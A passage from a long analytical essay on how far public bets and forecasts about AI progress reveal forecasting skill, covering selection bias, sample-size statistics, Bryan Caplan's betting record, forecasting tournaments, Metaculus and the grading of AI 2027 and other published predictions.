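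Optimists with very short forecasts also drop out of betting, which hides losses on their side. Some expect to have no use for the money, and some decline when challenged. Gwern found about 41 open predictions on Long Bets that he would have liked to bet against or otherwise profit from, but few or none of his offers led to a bet. By his count, anyone who had bet against every expired prediction would have won more than three-quarters of the time.

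That figure is the best evidence that doubters would have won the missing bets, but Long Bets covers far more than AI, and Gwern did the judging himself. Some predictions are also that a new development won't happen. One that was still open in 2017 was that no fully autonomous car would be on sale to the general public by 2025.

Overconfident optimists also accept bets they should refuse, which favours skeptics. Tromp made his 1997 offer to test for this overconfidence, and Cook accepted and lost. Whoever makes the offer also has an advantage, because they choose the claim and usually propose the deadline. Skeptics proposed four of the five main-list bets for which the proposer is known (Levy's in 1968, Tromp's, Vitor's, and Barnett and Besiroglu's), but won only two of those four. Besiroglu proposed the fifth as an optimist and won.

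Winners have more reason than losers to write about a bet. That alone favours neither side, but an optimist usually wins when a new model does something impressive, while a skeptic usually wins when a deadline passes and nothing has happened. People may therefore report optimists' wins more often. Suppose each side wins 50 bets, and people report 90% of the optimists' wins but only 60% of the skeptics'. The public record would then contain 45 wins for optimists and 30 for skeptics.

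In the known cases, though, winners didn't do most of the reporting. Alexander announced his own win, but Barnett and Litt publicly conceded their bets, and Christiano published an account of losing his on driverless taxis. These people value admitting mistakes, and bettors who don't may have unreported losses.

Premature claims of victory favour optimists, because only optimists can seem to have won a bet before its deadline. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 and later withdrew the claim, but some people who saw it may not have seen the withdrawal. Anyone compiling results can catch such errors by checking the bets' terms, so premature claims probably distort public impressions more than they distort this tally.

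### What a register would have to record

Most of these effects favour optimists in a list of recent bets, as does the timing of wins. But nobody has measured the effects for AI bets, and overconfident optimists accepting bad bets could outweigh several weaker effects. The net direction is therefore unknown, though my guess is a modest bias toward optimists since 2020.

Even modest secrecy could matter with so few cases. If skeptics had won three more bets since 2020, the true record would be 3–3, but it would look like 0–3 if none of the three became public. That would happen one time in eight if each bet had a 50% chance of becoming public, and about half the time if each had a 20% chance.

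A useful register would list each bet when the parties agree to it, with its terms, its odds and each side's estimate of its chance of winning. It would allow any odds and publish a result on the deadline even if both bettors had lost interest. Long Bets does some of this, but it requires even odds, so its odds don't show how confident people are.

It would also have to record refusals. Commenters under Kaufman's post complained that a prediction can stay on Long Bets after its author has turned down a challenger, and that the page doesn't show the refusal. Readers therefore can't tell whether nobody wanted to challenge a prediction or its author refused to bet on it.

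A bet offered on clear terms can be scored whether or not anyone accepts it. A register of offers could therefore record in 2029 whether deBoer would have won the bet he offered Alexander, even if Alexander never replies. If optimists won 60% of the accepted bets but would have won only 30% of the refused ones, the difference would show how much the selection of bets had favored them. The register would have to sort offers by who made them and who refused them, because a skeptic's refusal of good odds leaves a different kind of result out of the record than an optimist's does.

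No register could include arguments in which neither person wrote down a claim and a date. To cover those disagreements, someone would have to ask a broad sample of people, including people who don't want to bet, for probabilities on the same questions.

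## How many bets it takes to show forecasting skill

Even in a complete and unbiased register, luck could decide who leads, because a person who guesses at random can easily win most of a handful of bets. Optimists lead 4–3 on the tally's main list, which is the closest possible score with seven entries.

### The tally against a coin

If a fair coin decided each of seven bets, optimists would win at least five of them 23% of the time (29 of 128 equally likely outcomes). Skeptics would have the same chance. One side or the other would therefore win at least five 45% of the time, so even a 5–2 score would not have been unusual.

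The table repeats the calculation for the scores in the tally, with skeptics' wins first.

| Results counted | Score | Chance the leading side does at least this well | Chance either side does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list, without concessions | 3–2 | 50% | 100% |
| Main list | 3–4 | 50% | 100% |
| Plus the public forecast | 3–5 | 36% | 73% |
| Plus uncounted bets | 4–7 | 27% | 55% |
| Main list, made before 2020 | 3–1 | 31% | 63% |
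| Main list, made in 2020 or later | 0–3 | 13% | 25% |
| All results, made in 2020 or later | 0–6 | 2% | 3% |

Researchers often call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Only the last row meets that threshold, and it relies on two bets that didn't meet the tally's rules and one exchange with no money at stake.

Litt and Helm-Burger did not bet at even odds, so a fair coin is not quite the right comparison. If each optimist had exactly a break-even chance of winning, optimists would win four or more of the seven bets 42% of the time using the 2026 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, and 50% using the 2030 version. They would win all three recent bets 6% or 9% of the time, depending on the version.

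The most striking pattern is that all three of the skeptics' wins came from the four bets made before 2020. If the three wins were distributed at random among the seven entries, all three would land among those four in 4 cases out of 35, or 11%. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because nobody picked 2020 as the dividing line before seeing the results.

### The sample a test would need

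A test of betting skill can fail in two ways. It can credit a lucky guesser with skill, or it can miss a bettor who really has some. The usual compromise accepts a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second, which statisticians call 80% power. To tell a bettor who wins a share p₁ of bets from one who wins a share p₀, the number of independent bets needed is roughly

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

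The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% false-positive rate and the 80% chance of detecting real skill. For a bettor who wins 60% of even-odds bets, compared with one who wins 50%, the numerator is 0.82 + 0.41 and the denominator is 0.1, so n is about 150. A bettor who wins 70% needs about 37 bets and one who wins 55% needs about 620, while the main list has seven bets from 58 years.

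With only seven bets, a forecaster must win all seven to pass the 5% test, because someone guessing by coin flip would win six or more 6% of the time. A forecaster with a 60% chance of winning each bet would go 7–0 about 3% of the time, and even one with a 90% chance would do so less than half the time.

A reader can judge how far the 4–3 record should shift their opinion without a significance test, by comparing the hypothesis that optimists win 60% of such bets with the hypothesis that they win 40%. Each optimist win favours the first by a factor of 1.5, and each skeptic win favours the second by the same factor. Three wins on each side cancel out, so the full record favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1.5.

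### Why probabilities are more informative than wins

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) calls counting wins "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing people's ability to estimate probabilities. Forecasting tournaments instead ask for a probability on each question and compute a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better.

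Even Brier scores need many questions to show skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points, on events that are really 50% likely. The perfect forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25 every time. The other might say 60% and score 0.16 or 0.36, which averages 0.26. The error adds only 0.01 to the average score, while luck moves the score on each question by 0.1 either way. The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is about as large as the effect of the error, and the worse forecaster still wins 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the worse forecaster wins 2% of the time.

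Under MacKay's formula for comparing two forecasters, one olympiad could settle little between Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%. If 8% were the right figure for each of a series of independent contests, Christiano's expected lead would take about 180 contests to reach twice the typical effect of luck. If 16% were right, Yudkowsky's would take about 340, and the olympiad is held once a year.

A tournament with many entrants may also fail to identify the best forecaster. Aldous simulated 300 contestants on 100 questions, with errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while some of the many slightly worse ones had errors that happened to move their forecasts toward the actual outcomes. The effect shrank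 when Aldous assumed that nobody was close to perfect. His model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which he admits is not true of real contestants. Still, the most successful AI bettor, picked out after the fact, may not be the most skilled for the same reason.

Estimates of how many resolved questions are enough depend on what they are for:

- *To get a usable score at all:* *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* says that Brier scores are unstable when a person answers fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions, and used 25.
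- *To pick out the best of a large group:* Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend starting with thousands of people, asking 100 or more questions and keeping the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence agency's tournaments, found its "superforecasters" in much this way.
- *To show that someone beats a prediction market:* Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that an edge of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 questions to detect with 80% power, and an edge of 0.01 about four times as many.

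*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, gives more pessimistic results for tournaments of ordinary size. With 100 questions, a significance test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. One reader asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions cannot reveal it. The employee answered that being consistently wrong by about ten points does matter, which seems right for anyone who has to act on the forecasts.

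### Bets that share a cause

All these figures are based on the assumption that the questions are independent. But most of the recent AI bets depend on one question, whether big neural networks of the kind behind ChatGPT keep improving as companies spend more on training them. If the networks had stopped improving in 2022, the skeptics would probably have won nearly all of those bets. The July 2025 olympiad alone affected three of the recent results.

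If every pair among n bets has the same correlation ρ, the n bets carry as much information about the average result as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent bets. Seven bets with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent bets. Adding more bets of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is two. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce 150 bets to the equivalent of 18.

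The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it is too high for the main list as a whole, since Levy's bets on chess had little to do with Litt's on number theory. If the correlation is 0.5 among Levy's three bets, 0.5 among the three recent ones and zero between all other pairs, the seven bets are equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones.

The one significant row in the table is also significant only if the bets are treated as independent. Suppose that half the time a single coin toss decides all six recent results, and the other half each result has its own toss. Any two results then have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that optimists win all six rises from under 2% to 26%.

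*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence that AI abilities move together. Zhu analysed 96 versions of leading AI models that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a set, including four meant to resemble paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single underlying factor accounted for most of what the benchmarks had in common. Newer models tended to score higher across the benchmarks, and a model's release date explained about half the variation in that factor.

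These correlations between scores probably overstate the correlation between bets. Bettors already expect newer models to do better, so their bets are correlated only to the extent that the surprises are. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than a single factor did, so the abilities are not all the same. None of the twelve benchmarks involved robots or cars, where progress has been slower.

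### Caplan's unbroken run

Bryan Caplan makes the best-known argument that a betting record can show superior judgment. In August 2020 he announced on the economics site Econlib that his friend Ben Haller had conceded a bet on whether Elizabeth Warren would become president, which took Caplan's public record to 21 wins and no losses. He wrote that a consistent record of wins is "almost all signal" and asked what would confirm superior judgment if such a record did not.

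If each bet were a coin flip, 21 straight wins would happen about once in two million tries. Another blogger on Econlib made a similar calculation when the run stood at 20. He argued that tens of millions of people invest in shares, so a few dozen will have records that good by luck, but very few public intellectuals have made and reported 20 bets.

Caplan's 21 straight wins rule out the idea that each bet was a coin toss. His critics say that he accepts only bets he is nearly certain to win. He would win 21 in a row 34% of the time if he had a 95% chance on each bet, 11% of the time with a 90% chance, and less than 1% of the time with an 80% chance. The run is therefore good evidence that his average chance was at least about 87%, because with a lower chance he would win all 21 less than 5% of the time.

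His bets suggest that he did it by backing the status quo at even odds. In 2011 he bet David Henderson $100 at even odds that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 enrolled at four-year colleges, then 29.6%, would be no more than a tenth lower in 2019. Henderson (2022) reported that the share had risen to 30.4%. One of his readers concluded that anyone offered even odds should back the status quo every time.

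In *Why I Win*, Caplan (2016) credits his winning bets to two habits. He starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction, and he looks for people who exaggerate and offers them a bet. Before betting on US unemployment with Tyler Cowen, he looked at all the figures since 1948 and assumed that the future would resemble the past.

Betting on "no change" is not enough to explain the run, though. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions about future events, of which 71% resolved "no", which gives a rough idea of how often "no" wins. At that rate, someone would win 21 bets in a row about once in 1,500 tries. Caplan must also have been good at choosing questions or opponents.

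How much credit Caplan deserves for his betting record depends on why people accepted his bets. Readers of *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* suspected that many opponents knew they would probably lose and were willing to pay $100 to make a point. Another reader noted that Caplan had not said how many bets he had turned down. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

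In *What a Bet Shows*, written when he had won 14 out of 14 bets, Caplan compares a betting record to a tennis ranking. One match may be luck, he says, but people who beat all challengers are skilled. Unlike a bettor, however, a tournament player cannot choose opponents or write the rules of each match. The analogy would be closer if Caplan had to take every reasonable bet against his public statements. He does endorse an oath to bet on any public statement or retract it, which would limit his choice if he and his opponents always kept it.

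Caplan's probable loss on the AI exams would not discredit his record. Someone with a 95% chance of winning each of 24 bets has a 71% chance of losing at least one, and Caplan wrote in 2020 that he would "almost surely" lose eventually. The loss does suggest that his record was a poor guide to his judgment of AI. The habit that had served him well on unemployment and college enrolment led him to greatly underestimate the chance of an AI getting an A in 2029.

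### Whether skill carries across fields

Forecasting skill is real and fairly stable. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world political events over two years, enough to compare individuals properly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that forecasters' past accuracy was the best predictor of their accuracy in the next season, better than any measure of how well they explained their reasoning.

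Researchers disagree more about whether forecasting skill carries over between domains. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) cites earlier research showing that some people forecast accurately across domains. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that exceptional ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others. Both can be true, since general ability can help in every domain without making someone reliable in a field they don't know.

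The evidence for a general forecasting ability is stronger. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events. One ability that predicted accuracy was paying attention to base rates, which Caplan credits for his success.

But a forecaster also has to know which base rate to use. Caplan used the failure rate of new technologies in general. The rate at which language models' test scores were rising would have favored Barnett's side. Tournament questions usually resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about who is good at predicting a technology five or ten years ahead.

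### A person, a camp and a theory

People use AI bets to argue that a particular person has good judgment, that optimists or skeptics as a group are better calibrated, or that a theory of AI progress is correct. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

Showing that a person has forecasting skill takes something like 100 resolved questions on the subject, with stated probabilities. Somebody else should choose the questions. Nobody on the main list has close to that many. Levy has three entries and won two. Someone guessing by coin flip would do at least that well half the time. Besiroglu lost as a skeptic and won as an optimist.

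Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, so a count of wins cannot measure it. If a camp is calibrated, about 30% of the events it calls 30% likely should happen. By the formula above, it would take about 35 independent events to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 50%, and each level of confidence needs its own test. To compare the camps, researchers would have to ask both the same questions and assign people to camps beforehand by their views. Adding members does not replace adding questions, because a thousand people who read the same blogs and answer ten questions are still tested on only ten events.

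Good calibration also would not prove that a camp knows much. Someone who knows that 30% of past AI predictions came true could say 30% every time and be perfectly calibrated, without being able to tell which predictions will come true next.

A single result can strongly favor one theory of AI progress over another if the two make sharply different predictions. Suppose one theory gives an event a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. If the event happens, the odds of the first theory relative to the second increase ninefold, compared with a factor of 1.5 from the whole 4–3 score. The recent bets share a cause, but that matters less here because the theories disagree about that cause. Together, the recent bets are one fairly strong test of the idea that language models would stall in the early 2020s.

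Settled bets are a much weaker test of more specific claims, such as that scaling up existing designs was enough, because terms like Alexander's allowed any kind of system. Cook and Tromp bet on when a Go program would reach a certain level, and either could have won for reasons neither had thought of.

The order in which abilities arrive is a better test of a theory. The writer whose post prompted the 2022 offer expected software skill to come before self-driving cars, while someone who thought driving was the easier problem would have predicted the reverse. A few well-chosen bets could settle that disagreement.

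## What larger forecasting records show

Seven bets are too few to separate skill from luck, but there are several larger sets of AI forecasts. In the best of them, the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers and asked everyone the same ones, so nobody could gain by finding a weak opponent. Others are lists of predictions that people chose and later graded themselves, and these share some of the weaknesses of a betting record.

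### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments, or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

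Four of the 38 questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
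| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off in every row. Christiano's forecast of 8% for the olympiad gold, made the same year, was close to the experts' figure and more than three times the superforecasters'. He is the skeptic in the tally only because Yudkowsky said 16%. In a bet against a typical superforecaster, he would have been the optimist and won.

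Under the credit rule Christiano applied to his exchange with Yudkowsky, the olympiad result alone would raise trust in the experts relative to the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the factors for all four rows gives about 65, which is far too high because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models and are closer to one surprise than to four.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected more of green technology than superforecasters had, and there their forecasts missed by more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The AI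 experts may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did, or people may expect more of whatever technology they know best. Four questions about AI are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Bryan Caplan wins most of his bets with something close to the no-change rule. That rule did well here partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. AI test scores move faster. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

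The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy in this tournament is not yet a reason to trust either side's view of the coming decades.

Superforecasters had also underestimated AI a year earlier. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict future scores on MATH and MMLU, and later a second one for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the real scores fell in the far upper tail of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. The superforecasters, from the forecasting company Hypermind, were the furthest off, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters'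 predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which describes the same contests, says instead that experts did worse than the other forecasters. The 2022 tournament fits the first account better, but both papers report that forecasters underestimated progress.

### Coding tests and task lengths

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to summaries of its design, the institute surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month, and the surveys will run through 2028.

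In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed in December. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

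A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so by the reader's count it added only two to what some AI could already do. The experts' 14% forecast amounts to about two problems, so their error for 2026 is three problems so far. The miss looks less dramatic in problems than in percentages, but it is still clear.

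The panel's forecasts of task length are another early comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times in five. The longest was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

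On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of the forecasts, with more than seven months to go. It also exceeded the public's forecast. The same experts gave 2030 as their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.

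Both questions ask for the best result by a certain date, so they have the same timing problem as the bets, and the panel's first errors were bound to be underestimates. But timing doesn't explain why the experts' 2030 figure for coding was passed so quickly.

### Metaculus on its own questions

Metaculus (2023) reviewed its own record on AI in a post last edited in March 2024. The review covers 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions whose answer is a number or a date, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. Metaculus scored the yes-or-no questions with the Brier score and the others with a related measure that averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off, and lower scores are better on both.

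| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Median of users | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted by users' past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Someone had claimed that Metaculus did little better than chance on AI, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of the questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 29% or 71% on every question will score about 0.207 on average, because p(1 − p) is 0.206 when p is 0.29. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions on the assumption that the users' median was perfectly calibrated, and the score was still worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The data are therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

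The review is less useful for comparing optimists with skeptics, because Metaculus did not test whether its users expected AI too soon or too late. It referred readers to an earlier analysis by the forecaster Charles Dillon and said too few questions had resolved since then to tell whether his conclusions still held. Many of the questions were about funding, laws, export bans or the popularity of research topics. The review also came out two months after GPT-4, so it does not cover most of the period in which optimists have been winning bets.

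### How people who expected fast progress did in 2025

At the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, opened a survey of forecasts for 2025. The 421 people who answered had mostly found it through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares their median forecasts with the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

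| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
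| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, which raised the starting scores on three of the tests. Some people forecast before that and some after.)

This group was much more optimistic than the panel of experts, and its forecasts of test scores were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On revenue, even this group expected only about half the actual figure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but correcting it still leaves the forecasts too low. Many people had assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, which from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given at most $19.2 billion.

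The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI raised all three. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the others did. The others were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

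The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published a bolder forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the first part of the story with events and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the story takes about eighteen months.

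The average hides large differences between measures:

- *Software repairs:* the story had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best was 74.5%.
- *Revenue:* OpenAI reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- *Valuation:* in the story the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that by October.
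- *Help with AI research:* progress was well behind, partly because the group had set the starting point too high.

The last item shows how hard it can be to grade a forecast. After the story appeared, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, and told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about where it had originally put early 2025. So the shortfall on this measure reflects a mistake about how much AI was already helping, as well as about future progress.

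The story's descriptive predictions held up better than its numerical ones, but they were easier to get right. The group correctly predicted that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents took off. It admitted that some of its other statements were already true when it published them. One failed prediction was that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The group now puts the lead at zero to two months.

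A scenario can also differ from its writers' forecast. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, said they had aimed for the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail, and that its pace matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, the group's rough median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2028, while in the story it arrives in March 2027. The writers therefore expected a result somewhat slower than the story, so the 65% figure counts more against the story than against their beliefs.

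At that pace, AI would begin taking over programming in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The group moved these dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects computing power to grow more slowly. One of the graders later commented on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the story since the grading. The AI Futures Project's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines.

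Kokotajlo had also made forecasts in a 2021 post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, but its author, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander lists errors in both directions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive.

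### Dated promises from the laboratories

People who run AI companies have done much worse than these forecasters. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this false "in the relevant sense" when the six months ended in September. Her verdict depends on rejecting the number of lines as the right measure, and Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant.

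Even a correct forecast of that kind could mislead people who took it as a forecast about software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study reported in October 2026. In that study, coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the extra code fast enough.

The same site tracks a claim by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Whether he was right depends on the kind of agent. Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, but few people regularly used the assistants meant to book trips and order food. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Taylor marked that mostly false.

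Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025, marking one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of the ten overestimated AI progress. In the tenth, from 2023, Taylor herself had doubted that AI would soon solve a certain kind of word puzzle. Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, that by the end of 2025 no single system would do more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

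She warned that her list is not a fair sample, since people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot to happen. Nobody reports it when an executive expects next year to be much like this one. Executives also need to attract investors and staff, so they gain more from a bold forecast now than they lose if it later proves wrong.

Several forecasts are still unresolved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta guessed in 2025 that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for his company's work on coding agents. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons", a claim no test could confirm. Anthropic has said it expects systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave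 that about a 6% chance, using the writer's own definition, but credited the company for naming a date.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a skeptic, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. He has reviewed them every year since, including in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025). *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the eighth review, has separate sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he was surprised to have missed eight years earlier.

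Cautious forecasters have mostly been right about self-driving cars, including those who bet against Christiano on driverless taxis. But anyone who ruled out a service like Waymo's in San Francisco until the 2030s would have been wrong. Both skeptics and optimists can make their records look good through their choice of dates, since near dates favor skeptics and distant ones favor optimists.

Brooks has recently made his predictions harder to grade. In mid-2026, he retired the tables he had used since 2018, because few dated events remained and many things had gone in directions nobody had expected (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He will still review the three fields every January, along with five newer predictions that run to 2036. In the one on cars, he predicts that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United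 States or companies abandon them (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*). He expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure. He has not predicted whether driverless cars will succeed, but a Tesla success would prove him wrong.

Whether a skeptic is right about humanoid robots can depend on whether the forecast concerns the robots themselves or investment in them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because the robots had no ready market. The report later called this its worst recent miss. Marcus predicted that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product", which could be true however much is invested.

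### What grading your own forecasts does to a score

Each year's State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A partial hit was broadly right but failed a condition, such as the size of a deal or the name of the company.

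The score depends heavily on how much credit a partial hit gets. It is 48% if only full hits count, 57% with half credit for partial hits, and 67% with full credit. The ten forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so they score 20%, 45% or 70% by the same three methods. Two of the publication's own pages also score partial hits differently. For the 59 forecasts made up to 2024, the audit gives 59% with half credit, while the State of AI Report scorecard reports "66% with partial credit", which is the score when every partial hit counts in full.

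The writers reasonably object to comparing their record with a coin toss, because most of their forecasts are about unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. But without a probability for each forecast, nobody can tell how much better than expected they did. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for events with a 10% chance and poor for events with an 80% chance.

Most of their missed predictions came true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but that took until 2022. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training one model, which they marked as a miss in 2024 but which later happened. With half credit, they scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics, which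 had four forecasts each.

In grading its own 15 predictions, the AI Futures Project could have reported the median, which put progress at 84% of the predicted pace. It instead averaged across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power and it thought those less informative about what AI can do. The reasoning is sound, and the group chose the less flattering number. But a range from 58% to 84% is too wide to treat a figure such as 65% as a measurement.

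Outside graders can also change a result, as Edwin Chen's staff did when they rejected Scott Alexander's first claim to have won his image bet. A reader of the Metaculus review similarly asked for its data and code, since a forecasting site has an interest in showing that its forecasts are good.

### How the larger records compare with the bets

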